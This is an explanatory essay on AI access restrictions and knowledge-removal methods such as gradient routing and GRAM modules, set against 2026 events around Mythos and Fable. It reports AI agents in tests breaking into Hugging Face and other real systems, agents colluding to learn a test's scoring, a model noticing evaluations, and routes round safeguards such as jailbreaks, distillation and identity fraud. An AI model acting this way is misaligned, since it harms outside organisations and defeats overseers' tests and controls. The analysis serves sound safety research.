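After approving members, Anthropic normally records their activity to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping, which makes misuse harder to detect. Members may use the models on their own systems but need separate approval to do security work for customers. Those customers receive only a finished product, such as a report or repaired code, and never send the model a prompt. This allows organisations that Anthropic hasn't vetted to benefit from the models.

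In April Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, but by October it was restricting particular uses instead. The guide describes Claude Opus 5.5 as the company's most capable cyber model yet, and Anthropic lists it as generally available. Anyone can use it to review their own code for flaws, but classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works. For an ordinary customer, these classifiers are the only barrier to the model's more dangerous skills. In May Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos.

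### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI adopted a similar approach soon after Anthropic. On April 30 it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to AppSec Santa. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in September the company offered defenders $1 billion in credits for its AI services. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. Price restricts access too. A small hospital may pass every check and still be unable to pay for a thorough scan of its software, while a well-funded criminal group could afford one. The credits may give defenders more tools, but their value doesn't measure how well the verification works.

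Google launched its Fairwind Program in September with a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. Flynn writes that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record, and requires it to limit access to its internal security teams, track their use, and not share or resell access. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google has since offered Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a cyber version of another model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

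On September 30, Google also gave Fairwind partners its new general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. These partners' use is limited mainly by their agreement with Google, which permits simulated attacks and malware analysis only for defence and academic research. An employee who ignored the agreement would face few technical barriers, so the safeguard depends on each partner supervising its own staff.

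Google planned to open Argon to subscribers of its most expensive plan once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), so defenders had exclusive access for 13 days. Anthropic's update says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average, so a partner who found one with Argon on the first day would typically still have been fixing it when everyone else got the model. A period this short can help Google test its safeguards, but it gives defenders little time to prepare. Fairwind members still have the advantage of access without guardrails, but only as long as the guardrails on the public version work.

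Anthropic said in its May update that it would make models like Mythos generally available only once it had far stronger safeguards. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A pause is the simplest access restriction, since people can't jailbreak a model they can't access. But it doesn't cover models Anthropic has already released or bind other developers.

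## If the capability remains in the model, who carries the risk?

Anthropic's pause keeps its newest models from the public, but Anthropic still has them. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI's power and people's control over it growing dangerously fast.

Critics of restricted access argue that it only moves the danger. Their argument runs as follows:

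1. Restricting access leaves the capability in the model's weights.
2. Someone must hold the weights, and someone must decide who may use them.
3. Whoever does this can make mistakes, suffer a theft or misuse the capability.
4. Safety therefore depends on that party's competence, security and motives.

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a user's post on Futurium promoting its own technical scheme, puts the argument bluntly, calling the risk "merely displaced" behind contracts and access controls. The post is a weak source, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

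### One model under two names

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026 is good evidence for the first premise. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two were the same model. Safeguards in Fable 5, the public version, redirected requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, released to a small group of vetted partners, lacked some of those safeguards.

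Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would therefore be using something close to Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. But Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and suspected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make them narrow or expensive, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study and stop the ones that worked.

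The second premise is also true, but the party that holds the weights need not be the one that decides who may use them. For example, a company can store a model while a government decides who gets access.

### Moving a risk can also shrink it

The argument shows that safety comes to depend on the gatekeeper. It doesn't show that restricting access achieves nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving everyone a model would bring a 30% chance of disaster. Restricting access leaves five ways for things to go wrong. Thieves may take the weights, or an insider or approved user may misuse the model. Someone may copy the capability by training another model on the answers. The gatekeeper may use the model for its own ends, or the model itself may do harm while the public has no access to it. If the chances of these failures are p₁ to p₅, and they are independent, the chance of at least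 one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

At 2% each, the total is about 10%. Restricting access would then cut the risk by two thirds, and nearly all the remaining risk would depend on the gatekeeper. At 7% each, the total is back to 30%, so restricting access doesn't reduce the risk. A company that is careless about one of these failures is probably careless about others, so the same policy could work well at one developer and achieve almost nothing at another.

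### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals the weights bypasses every access restriction. Restricting access may also make theft more tempting, because a model that nobody can buy is worth more to a thief. Data filtering makes theft less tempting, because the filtered model contains less worth stealing.

Outsiders can't easily judge how likely a theft is, because a developer may not notice one, or may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. The public evidence is mostly indirect. For example, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fortune learned of Mythos because a security lapse left details about it in a publicly accessible database. The lapse exposed information about the model, not its weights, which a company would presumably guard much more closely. Still, it shows that a developer worried about its model's hacking skills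 can make an ordinary security mistake.

### Contractors and approved users

A developer's staff, contractors and approved customers already have access to a restricted model. This seems to have caused trouble in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was, partly from information that hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

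Several outlets carried this account, but those that name a source cite Bloomberg, so they don't confirm it independently. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic told the news agency AFP it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". That statement doesn't establish whether the report was accurate.

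If it was, even perfect vetting of Anthropic's partners wouldn't have helped, because the group got in through a supplier. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access as well, and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have breached the model. This is speculation, since weak access controls don't show who else has got in.

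The damage was limited because these people could use the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found them. But they apparently kept their access for some time, which suggests that monitoring was slow to detect them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Customers without access to a model's weights can still copy much of what it does by training another model on its answers, a form of distillation. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that restricting access gives some protection against this, because knowledge that a model suppresses mostly doesn't pass to a copy. Similarly, someone who asks Fable 5 about hacking gets answers from Opus 4.8, so a copy trained on those answers would learn from them only what Opus 4.8 discloses. But Fable 5, the stronger model, still answers ordinary programming questions. Since skill at programming carries over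 to finding flaws in software, a copy could probably gain some dangerous ability from harmless answers.

Defending a model against copying can create other problems. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, reports that Fable 5 sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8 without telling users, although it told them whenever it switched models for any other reason. Researchers complained that Anthropic was misleading its customers and hampering open-source research. The company apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. But any company that hosts a model can secretly give some customers worse answers, whether for safety or for profit.

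### Use by the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper with perfect security could still use the capability for its own ends. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes selective access as "a new power center in cybersecurity", because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now a firm that a developer turns away may lose business to an approved competitor, even if the developer didn't intend to favour either.

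The developer can also use its strongest model to build the next one. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI co-wrote a September paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. If the paper is right, a company that keeps a model to itself may be both protecting the public and extending its own lead.

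Rules about releasing models don't cover this kind of use. The US government's voluntary vetting scheme, for example, covers the period before a public release, so a developer that never releases a model may never go through it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief from the Brennan Center (a law and policy institute), Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". Most of the evidence concerns what gatekeepers could do and how little outsiders would know about it. It doesn't establish that any developer has deliberately used a withheld model against other people.

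### Harm from a model the public can't use

A model can also do harm while still inside the company that made it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. These figures are estimates, because the investigators read most of the records with AI tools that often made mistakes.

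OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Gioino, those models were also running without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

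Developers have a good reason to switch safeguards off in such tests, since they learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to try. But this means they run the model in its most dangerous form while they are still finding out how dangerous it is. Chan also told reporters that models inside the companies often haven't had much safety testing, and that the tests developers publish may not reflect how they actually use the models.

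Mythos Preview shows why testing before internal use may not be enough. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and that the final version is much better.

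In these cases, carrying the risk can mean controlling it, as the developer does, or being among the other people who could be harmed. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in whether the safeguards were on. Even if a company avoids public models it considers unsafe, it can still be attacked by a model it has never heard of.

Removing knowledge has an advantage here, because a model without a dangerous ability also lacks it inside the laboratory. But the ability in all these incidents was hacking, which developers can hardly remove from a model that is good at programming. Containing such a model is the problem Bostrom describes as keeping an AI in a box.

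### The restrictions of June 2026

For a few weeks in June 2026, the US government decided who could use some of the most capable models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a scheme to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. ABC News reported that participation was voluntary for developers and the details were still incomplete. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

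According to the Stimson Center, Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, told senior White House officials on June 12 about a way to jailbreak Fable 5. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a government order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

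Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic says the models had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that the research showed no risk beyond those other public models also pose.

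Government allies gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, notes in the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no public evidence shows which side is right. Krikorian opposed the shutdown but was inclined to believe the people who had seen secret briefings on the threat.

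The order affected users unequally. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers of Mythos, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, which it had reportedly gained only that month.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared a limited return of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) specifies that the recipients were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

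Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted its controls on June 30, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Both models returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The version with fewer safeguards may have come back first because the government was judging users as well as models, and a few vetted organisations are easier to supervise than hundreds of millions of strangers. But on that reasoning, the government would have had to treat Fable's safeguards as nearly worthless, and it published nothing to support that view.

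### Who was the gatekeeper?

Anthropic had built the safeguards, chosen the partners and stored the weights, so it seemed to control access until the government overruled it in a single evening. Amazon also influenced the outcome by reporting the jailbreak. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, a ban on foreigners ended up applying to everyone.

An honest user therefore needed approval from several parties, any of which could refuse, but someone who stole the weights would need no approval. Adding the government as a second decision-maker did not protect the weights, which were still only as safe as the systems that stored them.

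ABC News reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The Stimson Center's essay suggests that, given this quarrel, people could reasonably worry that officials might use safety controls to discipline a company. The quarrel doesn't prove that officials did so. OpenAI also limited its model at the government's request, and these accounts describe no such quarrel between them.

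Access has since been partly restored. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more users (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a newer version as available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. But the government kept its role. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration hadn't published, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

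### The objection to concentrated power

The Stimson Center's essay argues that restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies and US agencies, and distract from repairing vulnerable software. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget. Other countries learned in June that Washington could cut off American models at will, which may push them towards Chinese ones. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

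Supporters of open models want to avoid access restrictions altogether. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't lose it because of a letter sent on a Friday afternoon. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions an open letter on the importance of such models and also describes the attack on Hugging Face, which gave supporters an example. Restricted access failed to contain the attackers. According to a Fortune headline that Gioino links to, Hugging Face then turned to Chinese open-source AI for its defence after the guardrails on American models got in the way.

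Krikorian argues that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. The evidence for this is mixed. His main example is the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview, but Mozilla had access to the model through a restricted programme. The example therefore shows that strong models help defenders, but not that everyone should have them. Having more defenders also helps less when repairs are slow, as they have been in open-source software. The Stimson Center's essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that any restriction is unlikely to last once rivals have similar models.

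Shevlane offered two replies to the objection. First, a company can apply access rules without writing them. A government or an independent body could set the conditions for using a model, just as governments set the minimum age for buying alcohol and shops check customers' ages. Second, Shevlane proposed a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access.

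June 2026 was an imperfect trial of this idea. A government did take the decision away from the company, but Anthropic learned of its restriction from the order itself, whereas an alcohol law sets the same age limit for every shop and tells them in advance. Krikorian wanted a stated threshold, written reasons, independent checks and a way to contest the decision. Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the order, agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. So two of the order's strongest critics accept much of Shevlane's reply, but they object that officials used the power without the rules that would justify it.

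Shevlane also replies that distributing a technology doesn't necessarily distribute power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they have no say over how others use it. The weakest people don't always benefit most, either. Widely available handcuffs mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. Shevlane adds that restricting access could protect people from the powerful, for example by denying a model to a government that would use it for repression.

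This reply is right about rule-making but understates the value of independence. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can't set rules for anyone else, but nobody else can switch off its copy. The example of repressive governments is also limited, because a developer can refuse a foreign government fairly easily but would find it much harder to refuse its own, as the order of June 12 showed.

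### The gatekeeper who decides what a model may know

Filtering still concentrates power, because the person or company doing it decides which subjects are too dangerous, which keywords to filter by, and how much harmless text to lose. A developer could use the same methods to remove information about an embarrassing scandal or an unwelcome religious movement.

Removing knowledge from a model is harder to use against particular people than restricting access. A filter applies to everyone who uses the model, including the developer's staff and the government, so nobody can use it to reward allies or cut off a critic. Applying one also takes another training run, which can't be done in an evening. If Fable 5 had lacked the ability to find flaws in software, a jailbreak couldn't have revealed it, and the government would have had less reason to act.

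But people may find this power harder to notice and challenge. Anthropic's customers knew within hours that they had lost Fable 5. Someone using a filtered model may not realise that anything is missing, especially if the developer hasn't published what it filtered. A virologist who does notice can't appeal to anyone who could quickly restore the knowledge.

Publishing the filter's rules would help, though attackers could use a detailed list of removed material to learn what to look for. Open weights provide another check against censorship, but they also weaken the safeguard, because anyone with enough skill and data can teach the model what the developer left out.

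For filtering to treat everyone equally, there must also be no unfiltered version. A developer could give the public a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one for its own staff, its government or its best customers. It would then decide what knowledge to remove from most people's models and who is exempt.

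## Can one model hold knowledge that only some users can reach?

Data filtering gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for approved users has to train both. If the filter removes virology, a vetted vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as a would-be bioterrorist, and the developer can't restore it for the researcher alone without more training. Each additional sensitive subject doubles the number of possible models, so four subjects allow 16 combinations, each needing its own training run. For the largest models, the cost would be prohibitive.

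Vetting people for a whole model is imprecise in a different way, because a user gets either everything the model can do or a weaker model for every task, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. For example, a biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology doesn't need help breaking into computers. They propose using a method based on a technique called gradient routing to train a single model with removable parts, one for each sensitive subject.

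### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

In ordinary training, any piece of text can change almost any weight. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that calculation by a mask. Weights update as usual where the mask is 1 and stay the same where it is 0. The mask depends on the text's label, so a developer can let virology papers change only the weights reserved for virology. The rest of the network still helps make the prediction.

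Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Routing* that limiting where a model learns something can also gather related knowledge there. They trained a model with 303 million weights and, in most of its middle layers, restricted learning to predict the word "California" to the first of the many numbers that represent each token. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once labelled text has made part of a network specialise, similar unlabelled text tends to change the same part.

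Absorption matters because labels are never complete. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues added spare units to a small model, steered what it learned from children's stories about forests and trees into those units, and then deleted them. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed knowledge of the subject better than filtering did.

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM) and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology and treated the text in three ways.

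| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero.

The resulting model was worse at biology than either of the filtered models trained for comparison. It kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the model whose filter had also removed those subjects, and restoring its biology took just as much retraining. However, the method made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient.

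Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

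SGTM can leave the full model, which approved users would get, weak in the restricted subject. With the strictest masking, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion. It had learned roughly as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so an approved biologist would have gained little from it. When the researchers let biology text change some of the shared weights, the full model became much better at biology, and the deletion still removed most of that knowledge.

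### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, which developed it with Anthropic. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of units that holds much of what the layer has learned. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places small modules beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

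h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers entering the block, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A module that is off adds nothing in any layer.

The researchers sort the training text into a general dataset and one dataset per sensitive subject. On general text, the core predicts and learns, sometimes with a randomly chosen module turned on, so that it learns to work with or without one. On virology text, for example, the core and the virology module predict together while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core and the other parts the subjects share learn from it only with a set probability.

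Roland and colleagues set that probability at 0.5 for their tests on real scientific text, so the shared weights were trained on about half of the virology batches. Unlike a perfectly filtered model, a GRAM model with its virology module deleted has therefore been trained on some virology, and experiments are needed to show whether the deletion works.

### Measuring what a model has lost

The usual measure of a language model's error, its loss, is hard to interpret because each further improvement takes more computing than the last. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject as it learns. For any other model, they then find how much training the baseline needed to reach the same loss:

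compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the model's loss ÷ baseline steps in the full run

Suppose the baseline model trains for 10,000 steps and reaches a loss of 2.3 on virology papers at step 4,000. Another model that finishes training with the same loss on those papers has a compute ratio of 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it does better. Developers want a high ratio for subjects they keep and a low one for subjects they remove.

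Much of what a model needs to predict the text of a virology paper is grammar and general scientific vocabulary, which it can learn from other text. Even a model that was never trained on a virology paper will score well above zero, so a ratio of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the virology knowledge remains.

### From children's stories to virology

The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights and gave four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules. They compared it with five filtered models and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. The table gives average compute ratios. The last column shows the results after the researchers briefly retrained each model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

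| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, while MaxEnt's removal almost disappeared. The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 looks small, probably because simple stories share most of their language whatever they are about. The difference is easier to see in the stories themselves. The researchers gave the model an opening in which Samuel hears a strange whirring before dawn. The model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and that he saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

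In the same stories, raising the probability of updating the core from 0 to 1 raised the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer has to choose how much quality to give up for a cleaner separation.

A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which is rare enough to stand in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that the virology module would learn virology and not just the format of a paper.

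GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept, and on the subjects removed. With the virology module on, the model's ratio for virology was about 0.98. The researchers could also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, the model's skill in the subject rose smoothly, while its general performance stayed the same.

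GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was mild, though, with half a million tokens of text on each subject, while the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* had more than 24,000 scientific papers. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to recover some of the knowledge, as also happens with filtered models.

They then trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind the baseline on the subjects they lacked. Larger models also resisted retraining better, partly because the amount of retraining text stayed the same while the training data grew, which made the attack relatively weaker. As with filtering, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The results for the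 two largest sizes come from a single training run each.

### What one training run saves

Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the 800-million-weight model, one with no sensitive subject and four with one sensitive subject each. GRAM took one run, which is the fivefold saving Roland and colleagues report. The saving depends on how many versions a developer wants. A developer that needs only a public model and a full one would halve its training runs.

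The same GRAM model could run with any of the 16 combinations of its four modules switched on. The researchers never trained it with all four on, but it performed as well on virology with all four as with the virology module alone.

A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small set of add-on weights, called a LoRA adapter, on each sensitive subject. In the main test, these adapters matched GRAM with the same amount of compute. The frozen model is also never trained on the sensitive text, an advantage that compute ratios don't measure. The adapters did worse when the researchers switched on several together.

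The adapters also did worse than GRAM when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 400 million weights by removing the labels from half of the training data. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so half of the sensitive material stayed in. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on. After the researchers deleted the modules, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. The tradeoff was that GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

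This is the best argument for GRAM over filtering, because developers can't label trillions of tokens accurately. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the result, but they haven't tested that directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like its examples, such as a long farming article that contains a dangerous protocol. A virology module may also be least likely to absorb those documents. The researchers list such uneven errors as an open question.

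### How far the results reach

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tried the method on a model close to the size of the leading ones, and Roland and colleagues admit it would complicate a developer's training system. They don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which could strengthen or weaken it. All their results measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the model's help.

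Entanglement limits GRAM as it limits filtering. The developer must put a shared concept either in the core, where everyone gets it, or in the module, where honest users without approval lose it. The separation may also look better than it is, as with the cybersecurity module, which learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems. Deleting this module makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but the models that alarmed Anthropic in 2026 owed their hacking skill largely to general programming ability, which would be in the core.

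In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that an attacker would first have to give the model a great deal of virology, and that a developer hosting the model could watch for this. That is a fair defence of a hosted model, but the developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer.

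### A credential check inside the model

GRAM requires the developer to decide which modules a user may have before the user asks anything. Wybitul's proposed credential system could instead use the modules to detect which questions need clearance. The model would start to answer every question, and a question about viruses would activate its virology module. A mechanism outside the model would detect the activation and check whether the user has clearance for virology. If the user doesn't, the mechanism would stop the answer.

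Asking for the answer in a cipher can defeat a classifier that reads the model's text, but it wouldn't defeat this check, because the model would still need the module to produce the content. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but lose access to the module's knowledge. However, the model could use any virology knowledge that had leaked into the shared weights without setting off the check. Wybitul describes the design as entirely theoretical.

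Huang and Singh (2026) have since built part of such a system in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They started with already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. They froze these models and added private sub-networks that only authorised requests could use. The system takes permissions from the operator's records, so nothing a user types can change them, and it denies access if a record is missing or garbled.

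Huang and Singh attacked their system in 64 scenarios, for instance by posing as an administrator or mixing approved and unapproved requests. No private sub-network ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have refused. For approved users, the private sub-networks raised the model's score from 51% to 72% on one test of using software tools but made almost no difference on another.

According to their paper, this proves only that a private sub-network that didn't run had no part in the answer. The public part of the model may still have the same ability. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't alter the weights, the software or the machine running the model.

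### A filtered model with a restricted library

*Deep Ignorance* suggests a simpler approach in a footnote. A developer could give a filtered model a library of sensitive documents and make it available only for trusted users. This would work because filtered models can still use information in their prompts, although that ability is a weakness when an attacker supplies the information.

The dangerous knowledge would then never enter the weights. The developer could add or remove documents without retraining the model, and could see which documents the model used to answer each user's questions. A thief who took only the weights would get a filtered model. The library would still be worth stealing, but if it consisted of published papers, a capable thief could assemble much of it anyway.

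It is unclear whether reading can replace training. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle this, because it required the models to read only one short passage at a time. A virologist wants a model that can spot when a result conflicts with three others, which takes broad knowledge of the field. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model gains less from material introduced after pre-training than from material included in it. That evidence concerns further training rather than reading, but it gives some reason to expect that a model introduced to virology late would lag behind one that learned it during pre-training.

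The library would also conflict with circuit breaking, a safeguard that mostly stopped the filtered models from using sensitive text in their prompts. A developer would therefore have to leave circuit breaking out of the version for trusted users.

### Who lacks the knowledge?

If a developer deletes the virology module from a GRAM model before publishing the weights, anyone who downloads them gets a model that lacks most of its virology knowledge. This counts as knowledge removal under the test of what the model would know on a stranger's computer. If the developer instead keeps the complete model on its own servers and switches the module off for most customers, it is restricting access, because a stranger with a copy of the complete file would have all the knowledge.

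For an ordinary customer of the hosted model, GRAM falls between removal and access restriction. Modules that are turned off for that customer take no part in producing the answer, so no jailbreak can bring out their knowledge, just as with a filtered model. But the developer's system decides which modules to turn off by checking a record of who the customer is. An attacker would therefore try to fool the identity check instead of the model, with a false certificate or a borrowed account. GRAM is still access restriction where the developer's own security and conduct are concerned, because the staff, and anyone who steals the complete weights, can turn every module on.

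A developer can guard the modules more closely than the core because they are separate sets of weights. In the 800-million-weight model, each module has 49 million weights and fits in a file of about 100 megabytes. This small size makes a module easier to protect but also easier to steal. If the core is already public, a thief needs only the module to reassemble the full model.

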